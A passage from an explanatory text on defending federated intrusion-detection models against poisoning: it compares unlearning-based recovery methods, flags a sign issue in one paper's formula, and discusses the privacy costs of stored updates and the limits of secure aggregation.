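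Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, keep only the malicious participants' last ten updates. The server averages them to estimate the direction in which each attacker was pushing, and uses a small clean dataset to find a nearby direction that would do the most harm. It moves the model away from that direction for about ten rounds while honest participants continue training, followed by 40 rounds of ordinary training. (The printed formula subtracts the malicious gradient from the model, which is what the poisoned training did too. Reversing the damage should mean adding it back, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.)

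They compared five methods on a digit classifier with 20 participants, six of them malicious and planting a backdoor.

| Method | Time | Backdoor success afterwards | Accuracy on normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 124 s | 0.5% | 97.3% |
| Crab | 338 s | 0.8% | 93.7% |
| Retraining | 406 s | 0.3% | 97.8% |
| FedEraser | 490 s | 1.1% | 91.8% |
| FedRecover | 744 s | 0.5% | 90.4% |

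FedRecover took longer than the retraining it was meant to replace. Cao and colleagues counted the rounds in which participants had to work and left out the server's calculations, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. The new method's advantage depends on having clean data and a correct list of malicious participants, and the tests used only images and news text. Retraining a detector with a few thousand parameters takes so little computation that an operator has little reason to accept the extra risk.

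All of these repairs also remove what the model learned from a wrongly flagged participant. If that participant was the only one that had suffered web floods, the repaired model may no longer recognise those attacks. The operator should test the repaired model on the backdoor and on every kind of attack that the old model detected.

### Stored updates and hidden culprits

Recovery methods that store past updates create a privacy risk, because updates can reveal the data behind them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the stored history may expose participants further if someone breaks into the server after training. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) raises the same concern about its own method, which uses saved models and updates to identify attackers afterwards. The extra risk comes from later break-ins, since anyone who controlled the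 server from the start could have copied the updates anyway.

The operator can limit this risk by keeping less data. With 1,000 gateways training the autoencoder, individual updates from 200 rounds take up 2.5 GB, and those from the last ten rounds take up 125 MB. The 200 shared models take up 2.5 MB and are enough for going back to an earlier version. The operator should set a fixed deletion date for individual updates, based on how long the check needs to reach a decision, and tell participants what it is.

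Under secure aggregation, the server has no individual updates to store, so it cannot use these methods to trace an attacker or estimate honest updates. Some schemes that work on hidden updates, such as Giskard, FLiPD and ClusterGuard, never identify the malicious participants. The model may be safe in that round while the infected camera remains in the house and sends more poisoned updates in the next. If the operator accuses a participant, it may have no update to show as evidence.

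An operator who chooses such a scheme can still respond based on what the attack targeted, without knowing which home sent the poison. If a test shows that the new model accepts scanning traffic from one type of camera, the operator can return to an earlier model and ask every gateway with that camera to run the infection search. This works only for attacks the operator thought to test for, and an owner who has altered the gateway's software can falsely report that the search found nothing.
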